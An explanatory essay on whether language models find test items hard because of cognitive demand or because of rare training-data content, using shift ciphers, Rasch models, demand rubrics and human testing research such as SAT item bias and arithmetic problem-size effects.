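# What makes a test item hard for a language model: cognitive demand or training-data frequency

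## Item difficulty, cognitive demand and training-data frequency

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers evaluate these models with tests, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or problems given to many models. Each question or problem is called an *item*. Most models fail some items. One explanation is that those items require more steps, more knowledge or closer attention from any solver. The other is that their words, numbers, answers or task types are rare in the model's training text.

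Cognitive demand and training-data frequency predict different results for 24 times 18 and 23 times 18. A person with a pencil does the same work for both, multiplying 20 by 18 to get 360 and then adding 72 or 54 to get 432 or 414. But 24 is more common in text than 23, and *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early model did noticeably worse with 23.

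The other pair uses a *shift cipher*, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It is written rot-k, where k is the number of places. In rot-13 the word "Well" becomes "Jryy", and in rot-12 it becomes "Iqxx". To decode either, a solver counts each letter back thirteen or twelve places. Members of online forums hide spoilers and puzzle hints in rot-13, but hardly anyone uses rot-12. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimate that rot-13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as rot-12. GPT-4, the stronger of the two models they tested, decoded their rot-13 example but garbled the same sentence in rot-12.

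Frequency may not be the only reason a model does better on one member of such a pair. Rot-13 and rot-12 also differ slightly in what they require. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting thirteen places forward or back leads to the same letter, so a solver who counts in the wrong direction still decodes rot-13 but gets nonsense from rot-12. This difference is a *confound*, a factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. Items that differ in frequency nearly always differ in something else as well, so a few striking pairs cannot show whether frequency is the cause.

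### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a language model processes a large body of text called the *pretraining corpus*. One public corpus, the Pile, is 800 gigabytes. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks of characters that can be a whole word, part of a word, one or two digits, or a punctuation mark. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

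Training does not single out arithmetic or ciphers, so a model practices them only as often as they appear in the corpus. The frequency explanation is based on this. McCoy and colleagues describe a model doing mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

Later stages of training complicate the link between frequency and difficulty. A model can answer 24 times 18 by predicting "432" immediately, or it can write out the partial products first. Intermediate reasoning written before the answer is called a *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model* is trained to write long chains of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Chains of thought turn one long problem into a series of short predictions, each of which may be common or rare in the training data. Reinforcement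 learning also gives a model practice that isn't included in frequency counts from the pretraining corpus. Most of the experiments by McCoy and colleagues, and all of those by Razeghi and colleagues, predate reasoning models.

### Difficulty

*Item difficulty* is how likely test-takers of a given ability are to fail an item. Measuring it requires answers from people or models who have taken the test. The simplest measure is the proportion of test-takers who get the item right. For example, *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests language models on Dutch word puzzles, scores each item by its average correctness over 27 model conditions.

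A proportion has an obvious weakness, which is that it depends on who took the test. Give the same item to stronger models and it will look easier. The Rasch formula, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, deals with this by placing test-takers and items on a single scale:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose an item has difficulty 2. For a model of ability 1, ability minus difficulty is −1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 0.27. The probability is 0.5 for a model of ability 2 and about 0.73 for a model of ability 3. A group of models of ability 1 would therefore score about 27% on the item and a group of ability 3 about 73%, although the item's difficulty is 2 for both groups.

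The formula belongs to a family of methods that psychologists call item response theory. The analyst finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Benchmark builders now do this for language models too. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, includes an estimated difficulty for each item, and its analysis groups these estimates under headings such as quantitative reasoning and world knowledge.

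That grouping already favours cognitive demand as the explanation, since it sorts hard items by the kind of thinking they seem to require. The difficulty values don't favour either explanation. If rot-12 items have a difficulty of 2 and rot-13 items a difficulty of 0, those values show that rot-12 items are harder but not why.

### Demand

*Demand* is what an item requires of any solver, such as reasoning steps, knowledge or attention, judged from the item itself. Pollitt, Ahmed and Crisp (2007), in *The Demands of Examination Syllabuses and Question Papers*, complained that school examiners constantly called papers "demanding" without a clear idea of how that differed from "difficult". On their account, which *Evaluating the CRAS framework* summarises, the demands of a question are the same for every candidate, and an examiner judges them before seeing any results. Difficulty measures how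 well a group of candidates then did, so a demanding question can turn out easy if everyone has revised it.

The simplest measure of demand is the *step count*, the number of operations needed to solve an item. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate one for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels from 0 to "5 or above" for one kind of demand, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. For example, a false-belief puzzle (Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, where will Sally look?) might rate 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An item's ratings make up its demand profile, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as the requirements a fully competent solver must meet.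 Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the same rubrics in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* and stress that an item's ratings are "independent of who answers it".

Zhou and colleagues then estimate a model's ability on each of the same scales. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, they predict that the model will fail because the item needs level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only 2. One of their methods turns such comparisons into a probability by applying the Rasch curve to ability minus demand. The demand rating, made in advance, replaces a difficulty estimated from answers.

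Two features of these rubrics make demand and frequency harder to separate than the definitions suggest. One of the 18 scales, "atypicality", rates how unlikely it is that the item has appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. This is a guess at frequency, and Zhou and colleagues class it as extraneous to cognition. The knowledge scales are harder to set aside. Their levels follow the stages of education from primary school to postgraduate study, and people write much more about primary-school science than about postgraduate chemistry. An item that demands specialist knowledge will usually have rare contents too, so showing that such items are hard does not establish which property is responsible.

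### Three kinds of frequency

*Frequency* is how often an item's words, numbers, entities or answer occur in the pretraining corpus. Researchers use the term for at least three different measures, and an item can be common by one and rare by another.

The contents of the item are the easiest to count. For 23 times 18, Razeghi and colleagues count how often 23 occurs, how often it occurs within a few words of 18, and how often it occurs near 414, the answer. Some numbers occur much more often than others. In December 2004, *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web* counted the web pages that contained each whole number up to 100,000 and found round numbers on far more pages than their neighbours.

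Another factor is *output probability*, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question. For example, the test material of McCoy and colleagues includes the sentences "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" If both are encoded in rot-13, they take the same work to decode letter by letter because they have the same number of letters, but the first is ordinary English and the second is gibberish.

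Counting does not help much with whole sentences, because an ordinary sentence may never have occurred in the corpus. Researchers instead measure how ordinary a string is by its *log probability*, the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. The model assigns a probability to each token given those before it, and the probability of the string is the product of these, so its log probability is the sum of their logarithms. If a string has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01, its probability is 0.001 and its log probability is about −2.3 − 4.6 = −6.9. Values closer to zero mean more ordinary text, but the comparison is fair only between strings of similar length, because each extra token usually lowers the value.

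Finally, *task frequency* is how often a kind of task, such as decoding one particular cipher, occurs in the corpus. It is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody labels the tasks in a web page. McCoy and colleagues estimated it by counting the documents that mention a given cipher in a public collection of web text, which they say is only a rough guide.

The two opening pairs test different things. In the cipher pair, the decoded sentence is the same both times, so the answer is equally probable and only the frequency of the task changes. In the multiplication pair, the task stays the same but the numbers and the answer change. A finding about one pair therefore may not apply to the other, and the claim that "the model fails on rare items" is vague unless it specifies what is rare.

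### Frequency is not contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. A model trained on an item and its answer may reproduce the answer from memory, in which case its score overstates what it can do. Developers have checked for this since at least 2020, when GPT-3's developers looked for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. They also reported that exact phrases of the form "23 plus 18" were rare in that text, and took this as a sign that the model was not simply recalling sums.

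Razeghi and colleagues object that such checks do not measure frequency at all. The question "What is 23 times 18?" could be absent from a corpus in which 23 and 18 each occur millions of times. Conversely, an exam question about an obscure person may appear in the corpus word for word, copied across dozens of revision sites, although the person's name occurs almost nowhere else.

Contamination and frequency also call for different remedies. A tester can delete a contaminated item or write a new one. Writing new items doesn't remove the effect of frequency, because any new multiplication problem has to use numbers, and some numbers are more common in training data than others. The tester can only measure frequency and take it into account.

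### What depends on the answer

Test scores often serve as evidence that a model can reason. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, and that nobody should claim a model can reason before showing that its success does not depend on how often the numbers appear in its training data. They add that equal accuracy on common and rare numbers would be necessary for the claim but probably not sufficient, since there is no settled definition of reasoning. A high score on hard problems is fairly direct evidence of ability if cognitive demand is what makes them hard, but if difficulty depends mostly on frequency, the same score may mean that the test-writers chose familiar material.

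DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged 79.8% on a benchmark built from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that this average gives no useful estimate of how the model will do on a single problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the company's account of the same research, makes a similar criticism of benchmark scores in general, which don't explain failures or reliably predict results on new tasks.

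If cognitive demand determines difficulty, a user can predict how a model will do on a new item by rating the item's demand and comparing the rating with the model's measured ability, without knowing anything about the training data. If frequency determines difficulty, the user needs counts from the training corpus, and developers of commercial models seldom publish their corpora. Razeghi and colleagues chose the models they tested partly because the corpus was public. Both factors may well contribute, in which case the user needs to know how much weight to give each. A firm that wants a model to read records in a private in-house format faces the same problem as someone with a rot-12 message. The format may be no more complicated than a public one, but the model has probably never seen it.

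## What each explanation predicts

Shift ciphers can help decide between cognitive demand and training-data frequency because the two explanations predict different results on them. The shift determines how much counting each letter takes, but the amount of counting has little to do with how often people write about that shift. Rot-13 is by far the most common, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear in tutorials on codes. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) describes four ways a language model might decode a word. Each implies a different curve of accuracy across the 25 possible shifts, though a model may well combine several of them.

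### Following the rule without errors

A model might move each letter back k places without ever making a mistake. This rule works for every k and every word, so accuracy would be 100% at every shift.

This account also predicts that temperature, a setting that controls how the next token is chosen, has no effect on accuracy. At temperature zero the program takes the token the model rates most probable, and at higher settings it sometimes draws a less probable one. A model that followed the rule strictly would give the correct token a probability of 1, so the program would always choose it. If a model decodes ciphers worse at a higher temperature, it isn't following the rule strictly. Error-free rule-following also cannot explain why some items are hard, because the model would get every item right.

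### Steps that sometimes fail

Suppose instead that the model follows the rule but each step has a small chance of going wrong. A solver can decode a letter from rot-k by counting k places backward or 26 − k places forward. Taking the shorter way requires min(k, 26 − k) steps, meaning the smaller of the two numbers. If each step fails with probability 0.02, a seven-letter word comes out right only when every step for every letter succeeds:

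accuracy = 0.98^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

At rot-1 the word takes 7 steps, so the predicted accuracy is 0.98 to the power 7, or about 0.87. At rot-12 it takes 84 steps, and the predicted accuracy falls to 0.18. The last column below gives the result for a model that can only count backward.

| Shift | Steps per letter, shorter way | Accuracy, shorter way | Accuracy, backward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | 1 | 87% | 87% |
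| rot-3 | 3 | 65% | 65% |
| rot-12 | 12 | 18% | 18% |
| rot-13 | 13 | 16% | 16% |
| rot-20 | 6 | 43% | 6% |
| rot-25 | 1 | 87% | 3% |

If the model shifts letters in whichever direction is shorter, the demand explanation predicts that accuracy falls until rot-13 and then rises, which makes rot-13 the hardest shift. But the predicted gap between rot-12 and rot-13 is only about two percentage points, and a tester would need several thousand words at each shift to detect it reliably. In practice, the two shifts should look about equally hard.

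The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably too simple. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using long, repetitive tasks such as adding numbers, reversing lists and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They report that a formula with a fixed, independent chance of error for each output token fits such data poorly. They propose instead that small errors accumulate over the length of the task in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold.

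In one simple case of their formula, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)), where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. With r set to 0.0001 for illustration, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 98% at 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy were also 63% at length 100, it would be 96% at 10, 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. With a threshold, accuracy therefore stays nearly flat and then falls steeply, so a model can make almost no errors on moderately long items but fail often on somewhat longer ones.

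The formula fitted most of their tests well, although its two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt make a good fit easier to get. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches between methods as the numbers being added get longer. The formula fitted again when their prompt imposed a single method. The accuracy of a step count therefore depends on guessing correctly which method the model uses.

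### Recalling what the training text contained

If a model relies purely on recall, it can do only the tasks that appeared in its pretraining data, so its accuracy follows task frequency. On shift ciphers, accuracy is highest at rot-13, lower at rot-1 and rot-3, and near zero at other shifts.

The two explanations' predictions differ more sharply for rot-2 than for rot-12. According to McCoy and colleagues' counts, rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text as rot-2. If each step has a 0.02 chance of failure, the noisy-steps explanation predicts a 75% chance of getting a seven-letter word right at rot-2 and 16% at rot-13, while the recall explanation predicts much better performance at rot-13. Rot-1 doesn't help decide between them because it is both common and easy, so both predict a high score.

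*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes an extreme case of recall, a table that stores situations with the right response to each and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, the table could play any video game well. More data would raise its score without making it any better at situations unlike the ones it holds. An item is hard for such a system when the table contains nothing similar, regardless of how many steps a person would need to solve it.

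### Weighing the evidence against what is likely

Language models rarely behave like pure lookup tables, so the more interesting version of the frequency explanation concerns probability. It starts from what models are optimized to do in pretraining. McCoy and colleagues compare this approach to predicting an animal's abilities from the problems it had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds each year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Similarly, knowing that a language model was trained to predict the next token of internet text should help to predict its abilities.

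Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior likelihood:

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer explains the input. The second, the *prior*, is the answer's output probability. In a cipher task the prior should not matter, because only one answer is consistent with the coded message and the first factor is zero for every other. But a trained network only approximates the cipher and gives other answers a small probability too, so the prior affects which answer it produces.

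Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose chain of thought decodes a word as S, T, A, Z. Suppose the word really is STAZ, and take the following numbers, which are invented. As text, STAY is 1,000 times as likely as STAZ. When the word is STAZ, the chain spells S, T, A, Z 90% of the time. When the word is STAY, the chain slips on the last letter and spells S, T, A, Z 1% of the time. The odds for STAY against STAZ are

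1,000 × 0.01 / 0.9 ≈ 11 to 1

so the model answers STAY. Every step of its reasoning was right and its answer is wrong. If the chain slipped only once in 10,000 words, the odds would fall to about 1 to 9 and STAZ would win. The prior therefore matters more when the steps are less reliable, and on the noisy account the steps are least reliable when there are many of them.

The same bias toward familiar words sometimes helps. If the word is STAY and the chain spells S, T, A, Z, the prior corrects the mistake. The probabilistic account predicts two accuracy curves for any cipher, with familiar words above nonsense words. It also predicts that correct chains will lead to wrong answers mostly for nonsense words, and that wrong chains will lead to correct answers mostly for familiar ones. Neither noisy steps nor recall of whole tasks explains that pattern.

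The effect of frequency can be large. Counting 30 letters takes one more step than counting 29, so if each step has a 2% chance of failure, accuracy should be about 55% for 30 letters and 56% for 29. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. They attribute the difference to the number 30 being more common in text.

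McCoy and colleagues also expect the probability of the question to matter, but less than that of the answer. A rare question lowers a model's accuracy only when the task depends on practice with that particular word or wording, whereas a rare answer is at a disadvantage whenever the model is at all uncertain. They predict that rare items will be harder than common ones, though a model could still solve both. They don't claim that a model actually calculates priors, only that it will behave much like a system that does.

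### Whether the two explanations compete

The training-objective and noisy-steps explanations partly answer different questions. Ku and colleagues borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. The argument from the training objective, that a system trained to predict text should favour probable text, concerns the problem, while noisy steps concern the procedure. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same model. Ku and colleagues' paper is not independent support for this point, since McCoy and Griffiths co-wrote it as well as the two papers on ciphers.

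Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence offers another way to separate the questions. He defines skill as how well a system does on a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not prepared for. He warns that developers can give a system skill by training it on enough data. Frequency could then explain how a model acquired an ability, and cognitive demand could explain which items exceed that ability. For example, a model may have learned to carry digits because sums are common in its corpus, and still fail on a 60-digit sum because it has too many steps.

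However, Chollet's discussion of chess points to a weakness in the idea of demand: what an item requires depends partly on how the solver approaches it. Psychologists in the 1970s thought chess required planning and reasoning because it does in people. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, won by searching through moves.

The same problem arises with rot-13. A model that has seen enough of it may know by heart that J stands for W, and then each letter takes one step instead of thirteen. With the same 0.02 chance of failure per step, its accuracy on a seven-letter word rises from 16% to 87%. Frequency has let the model skip the counting without making it better at counting. Demand has to be rated from the item before anyone looks at the answers, as the definition requires. Otherwise, someone could defend the demand explanation by saying that rot-13 is easy because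 it takes few steps *for this model*. If step counts can be adjusted this way after seeing the results, no result could disprove the explanation.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, combine frequency and complexity in one quantity. They study a simplified network that learns several tasks at once and can hold only a limited number of features, the internal directions it uses to represent its input. They prove that the best such network keeps the features with the highest *utility*, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's weight in that task.

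In an invented example, a common task makes up 90% of the training examples, and its three features have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their utilities are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. A rare task makes up the other 10%. If the rare task is simple, with a single feature of weight 1, that feature has utility 0.10, and a network with room for three features learns it instead of the common task's weakest feature. If the rare task is complex, with four features of weight 0.25, each has utility 0.025 and the same network learns none of them. A network with room for seven features learns everything. Rarity and complexity both lower the utility of a task's features, so a network with limited room can fail to learn a task because of either one or a combination of the two.

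Huang and colleagues then trained real language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text mixed with artificial tasks, and only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. They varied task frequency and model size but not complexity, which they consider difficult to define for natural tasks. The evidence that complexity trades off against frequency comes mainly from the simplified network.

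Demand also sets a limit that more training text cannot remove. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats computational hardness and unfamiliar questions as separate sources of error that can act together. If no feasible computation can solve a problem, a model will fail on it even if its training data is full of similar problems.

### Versions that data could refute

The explanations conflict when each is taken to be sufficient on its own. The strong demand claim is that two items with the same demand are equally hard for a model, regardless of how common they are. A reliable gap between items that differ only in frequency would refute it. So would a clear lead for rot-13 over rot-12, after allowing for the advantage rot-13 gets from using the same shift to encode and decode. The strong frequency claim is that two equally common items are equally hard, regardless of how many steps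 they need. A steady fall in accuracy with step count among equally rare shifts would refute it. GPT-4's cipher results showed both kinds of effect, so neither strong claim holds for that model on that task. The open questions are how large each effect is and whether it persists in later models and other tasks.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the test may just have been too easy. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the reasoning model o1 common and rare versions of five tasks and found similar scores on each pair. On harder versions of two of the tasks, o1 scored higher on the common version. It also formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Token counts can therefore reveal a difference that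 accuracy scores miss, but they cannot show whether the extra tokens are due to the task's rarity or its cognitive demand.

The table assumes that the items are hard enough for the model to make some mistakes. The frequency column covers both recall and the model's tendency to give probable answers.

| Comparison | If demand decides | If frequency decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 against rot-2 | Rot-13 much harder | Rot-13 much easier | Separates them |
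| Rot-13 against rot-12 | About equal | Rot-13 much easier | Separates them |
| Rot-1 against rot-12 | Rot-1 easier | Rot-1 easier | Fits both |
| Equally rare shifts, few steps against many | Many steps harder | No difference | Separates them |
| Familiar word against nonsense word, same shift and length | No difference | Familiar word easier | Separates them |
| Counting 30 letters against 29 | Almost equal | 30 easier | Separates them |
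| Long sum against short sum | Long sum harder | Long sum harder, because long numbers are rarer | Fits both |
| Postgraduate chemistry against primary-school science | Chemistry harder | Chemistry harder, because people write less about it | Fits both |
| Larger model against smaller one on a rare, complex task | Larger model better | Larger model better | Fits both |

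## Word frequency and cultural familiarity in human tests

Test-makers had to separate cognitive demand from frequency long before anyone tested a language model. The hard words on a vocabulary test are mostly rare, and a hard reading passage often describes a way of life unfamiliar to the reader. Psychologists have measured both effects in people, and several of their methods also work on models.

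### Vocabulary

Knowing what a word means takes almost no reasoning, so frequency should matter most in vocabulary items. Designers of vocabulary size tests rely on this when they sample words from a frequency list and use the results to estimate how many words a learner knows.

Hashimoto (2021), in *Is Frequency Enough?*, checked the assumption by testing 403 learners of English on 500 of the 5,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English. The correlation between a word's frequency and its Rasch difficulty was 0.50, so a straight-line prediction from frequency accounted for a quarter (0.50 squared) of the variation in difficulty.

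Stewart, Vitta and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship between Word Difficulty and Frequency*, replied that the relationship is clear but not linear. Word frequencies fall steeply and then level off. The word at rank 200 occurs roughly half as often as the word at rank 100, but the word at rank 5,000 occurs only about 2% less often than the word at rank 4,900. A straight line fitted to the ranks treats both gaps as equal, so researchers usually take the logarithm of frequency. Hashimoto's list also stopped at 5,000 words, and leaving out rarer words tends to lower a correlation.

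Even with the right curve, frequency does not fully explain word difficulty. Canning, McLean and Vitta analysed the scores of 2,999 Japanese university students on 80 English words. They used five properties of the words to predict difficulty because frequency alone had left some of it unexplained in earlier studies. McLean and Vitta had both signed the reply to Hashimoto defending frequency, but they did not treat it as the only cause. A Japanese student may know an uncommon English word because Japanese has borrowed it, which word counts from English text would not show.

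Word frequency may also matter in tests of factual knowledge. In *Word usage frequency from SUBTLEX and dlexDB explains knowledge item difficulty*, Ludewig studied 99 political knowledge items answered by 250 German school students. The reasoning was that people learn facts mainly through language, so common words in an item suggest that students have had more chances to learn its content. On this view, word frequency could predict an item's difficulty even when its words are easy to read.

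### Predicting difficulty from the features of items

A single correlation cannot show how much of an item's difficulty comes from frequency and how much from demand, but a regression on several features can, if the items are suitable. Gerhard Fischer's *The Linear Logistic Test Model as an Instrument in Educational Research* (1973) built such a regression into the Rasch formula. In place of a separate difficulty for every item, Fischer wrote

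difficulty of item i = q_i1 × η_1 + q_i2 × η_2 + … + c

Each η (eta) is the difficulty of one mental operation, and c is a constant that sets the zero point of the scale. Baghaei and Kubinger explain in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling* that each q is the number of times the analyst expects an item to need that operation. The analyst sets the q values before seeing any answers, then estimates the η values from the answers.

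Suppose that adding one column of digits has difficulty 0.3, carrying a digit has difficulty 0.8, and c is 0. Then 42 + 36 has difficulty 0.6, because it has two columns and no carry, and 47 + 38 has difficulty 1.4. By the Rasch formula, a test-taker of ability 1 gets the first sum right about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. The analyst can use the same two numbers to predict the difficulty of sums that nobody has attempted. If those predictions fail, the analyst has the wrong list of operations.

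Baghaei and Kubinger note that analysts also use the model for influences unrelated to the ability being tested, such as an item's position in the booklet. A tester could therefore add a column for rarity and estimate its weight alongside the weight for steps.

A tester can separate the effects of rarity and step count on difficulty only if the two vary separately across items. Suppose three items have 1, 2 and 3 steps, rarity scores of 1, 2 and 3, and difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. Steps alone predict difficulty perfectly, but so does rarity alone, or an equal weighting of both. Testing more people would not help, because steps and rarity would still rise together. The tester needs some items with many steps and common contents, or with few steps and rare contents.

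Susan Embretson's *Construct Validity* (1983) explains why high correlations between tests don't show what makes their items hard. It separates evidence about the processes, strategies and knowledge people use to answer items (*construct representation*) from evidence about how scores relate to other measures (*nomothetic span*). If scores on a cipher test correlate with scores in mathematics, that is evidence of nomothetic span. It would help a school choose students, but it would not show whether a cipher item is hard because of its steps or because of its rarity. Correlations between AI benchmarks likewise don't show why their items are hard.

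### The same passage for two groups of readers

In early studies of cultural familiarity, experimenters gave people one story from their own culture and one from a foreign culture, and people usually remembered the familiar story better. But the foreign story might have been harder for anyone, so these studies couldn't separate the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of the story itself.

Steffensen, Joag-dev and Anderson (1979) removed this confound by having Indian and American readers each read two passages, one about a typical Indian wedding and one about a typical American wedding (study described in Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981, *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*). Each group read its own culture's passage faster, recalled more of it, and distorted the foreign passage to fit its own customs. If one passage had simply been more demanding, both groups should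 have done worse on it, so the difference came from what the readers already knew.

Reynolds and colleagues then looked for a similar effect within one country. They gave 186 American eighth graders a letter in which boys trade insults in a school lunch line. The exchange could be read as a fight or as "sounding", a game of ritual insults played mainly in Black communities. Black students were more likely than white students to read it as verbal play rather than a fight. The effect was modest, since many Black students read it as a fight too.

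Word frequency would not have revealed this difference, because the letter uses mostly ordinary words and readers differed in whether they knew the custom. An item can therefore score as familiar on word frequency even when it describes an unfamiliar situation.

### Differential item functioning and the SAT

*Differential item functioning* means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. The groups must have equal ability because a group with worse schooling will do worse on most items, so a gap on any single item would be weak evidence about that item.

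To detect differential item functioning, testers compare people from different groups who have the same total score. Suppose that 40% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers in group A get an item right. Group A is 30% low scorers and 70% high scorers, so 68% of it succeeds. Group B is 70% low scorers and 30% high scorers. If the item worked the same way for both groups, 52% of group B would succeed (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80%). If only 46% do, the gap between the groups is 22 percentage points, but only 6 of those points are differential item functioning.

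Roy Freedle, a former researcher at the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, argued that among students with equal scores on this American college admission test, white students did better on the easier verbal items and Black students did better on the harder ones. An ACT research report, *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, notes that Freedle and Kostin had found this pattern in four types of verbal item in 1990.

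Freedle's explanation, as summarised in Atlanta Black Star's *4 Ways the SAT Is Culturally Biased Against Black Students* (2014), was that hard items tend to use long, uncommon words, while easy items use short, common ones. He argued that the common words have more meanings, some of which differ between white middle-class and poor minority neighbourhoods. According to Inside Higher Ed, he also thought that students are more likely to learn difficult words through study than from the people around them. If he was right, a common word can be less familiar to some test-takers than its overall frequency suggests, because the frequency count combines several meanings.

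Freedle (2003) proposed an extra score based only on the hard items in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*. He claimed it would cut the average gap between Black and white test-takers by a third and raise some minority students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points.

The replies from ETS concentrated on Freedle's arithmetic. The main objection in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (Dorans, 2010) is that he divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted an item, when he should have divided by the number who were given it. Suppose that half of a group run out of time before attempting a late item, and 40% of the whole group answer it correctly. Freedle's method gives 80%. The item then looks twice as easy for this group as for an equally able group in which everyone attempted it and 40% answered correctly. A tester can easily make the same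 mistake with a language model by dropping the items on which it refused to answer or hit its length limit.

Other critics attributed the pattern to guessing. Santelices and Wilson (2015), in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*, summarise the statistician Howard Wainer's argument that the pattern Freedle saw is a statistical artefact, which can appear even if no item is unfair. Total scores depend partly on luck, so when an analyst matches two students with the same score, the one from the lower-scoring group has, on average, had slightly more luck. That student will do a little worse on easy items, where ability matters most, and about as well on very hard items, where many people guess.

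Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated the analysis with newer tests and corrected some of the technical faults. They confirmed the pattern for African American students on verbal items but, Inside Higher Ed reported, did not find it for Latino students. Neither they nor Freedle found a problem in mathematics.

Their samples were small, with 700 to 900 African American test-takers for each year's tests. Dorans pointed out that the correlation between differential functioning and the proportion of correct answers on the same 1999 items was −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in another. A negative correlation means that African American students did relatively worse on easier items. Using the full national data, with 28,753 African American and 227,931 white test-takers, Dorans found a correlation of −0.18 for the 1999 edition and −0.02 for the 1994 edition. The largest disadvantage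 on any of the 78 items in the 1999 edition was 9 percentage points.

The full data are better evidence than the small samples, although Dorans worked for the company whose test was in dispute. They indicate a weak pattern on one edition and almost none on the other. Santelices and Wilson later wrote that the pattern existed but was less common than Freedle had reported. They also found that a score based on hard items predicted college results no better than the ordinary SAT score.

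None of these correlations directly tests Freedle's explanation, because they relate group differences to difficulty without measuring which words each group had heard. Item properties may not explain much anyway. *Item Properties Associated With DIF on the ACT* (2023) applied machine learning to thousands of ACT items, and the available properties explained between 0% and 40% of the variation in differential functioning. Matching on ability applies to models more easily than the SAT findings do, since a tester can compare two models instead of two groups of students.

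### Why 9 + 7 is harder than 2 + 3

Arithmetic is a cleaner case because step count and practice are both easy to define. People are slower and make more mistakes on larger sums, which psychologists call the *problem-size effect*.

One explanation for why larger sums take longer is cognitive demand. Groen and Parkman, in *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition* (1972), proposed that children start from the larger number and count up by the smaller one, so 9 + 7 would take seven steps and 2 + 3 would take two. But educated adults remember most of these sums and are still slower on the larger ones.

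The other explanation is practice. Ashcraft and Christy, in *The Frequency of Arithmetic Facts in Elementary Texts* (1995), counted addition and multiplication problems in American textbooks for grades one to six and found that problems with small numbers appear more often. Such counts are the closest that research on people comes to counting a training corpus. But they don't show whether large sums are hard because children practise them less, or whether textbook writers include fewer of them because children find them hard.

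In *Why Is 9 + 7 Harder Than 2 + 3?* (1995), Zbrodoff used an artificial arithmetic with letters, in which A + 2 = C because C is two letters after A, the same shift as in rot-2. Adults have almost no practice with it, so the experimenter can control how often they see each problem and vary practice separately from the size of the number added. If difficulty depends on size, A + 5 should stay slower than A + 2 however much people practise both. If it depends on practice, the gap should shrink, and extra practice on the larger problems might even reverse it.

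People who are new to letter arithmetic count out the answers, so larger numbers take more steps and more time. With practice they begin to remember the answers and the gap narrows. Zbrodoff explained the ordinary problem-size effect by *strength*, which is how firmly practice has fixed an answer in memory, and *interference*, which is confusion with similar problems. On that account, size affects adults mostly indirectly, through how often they practise a sum and how easily they mix it up with others.

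### Estimated exposure and counted exposure

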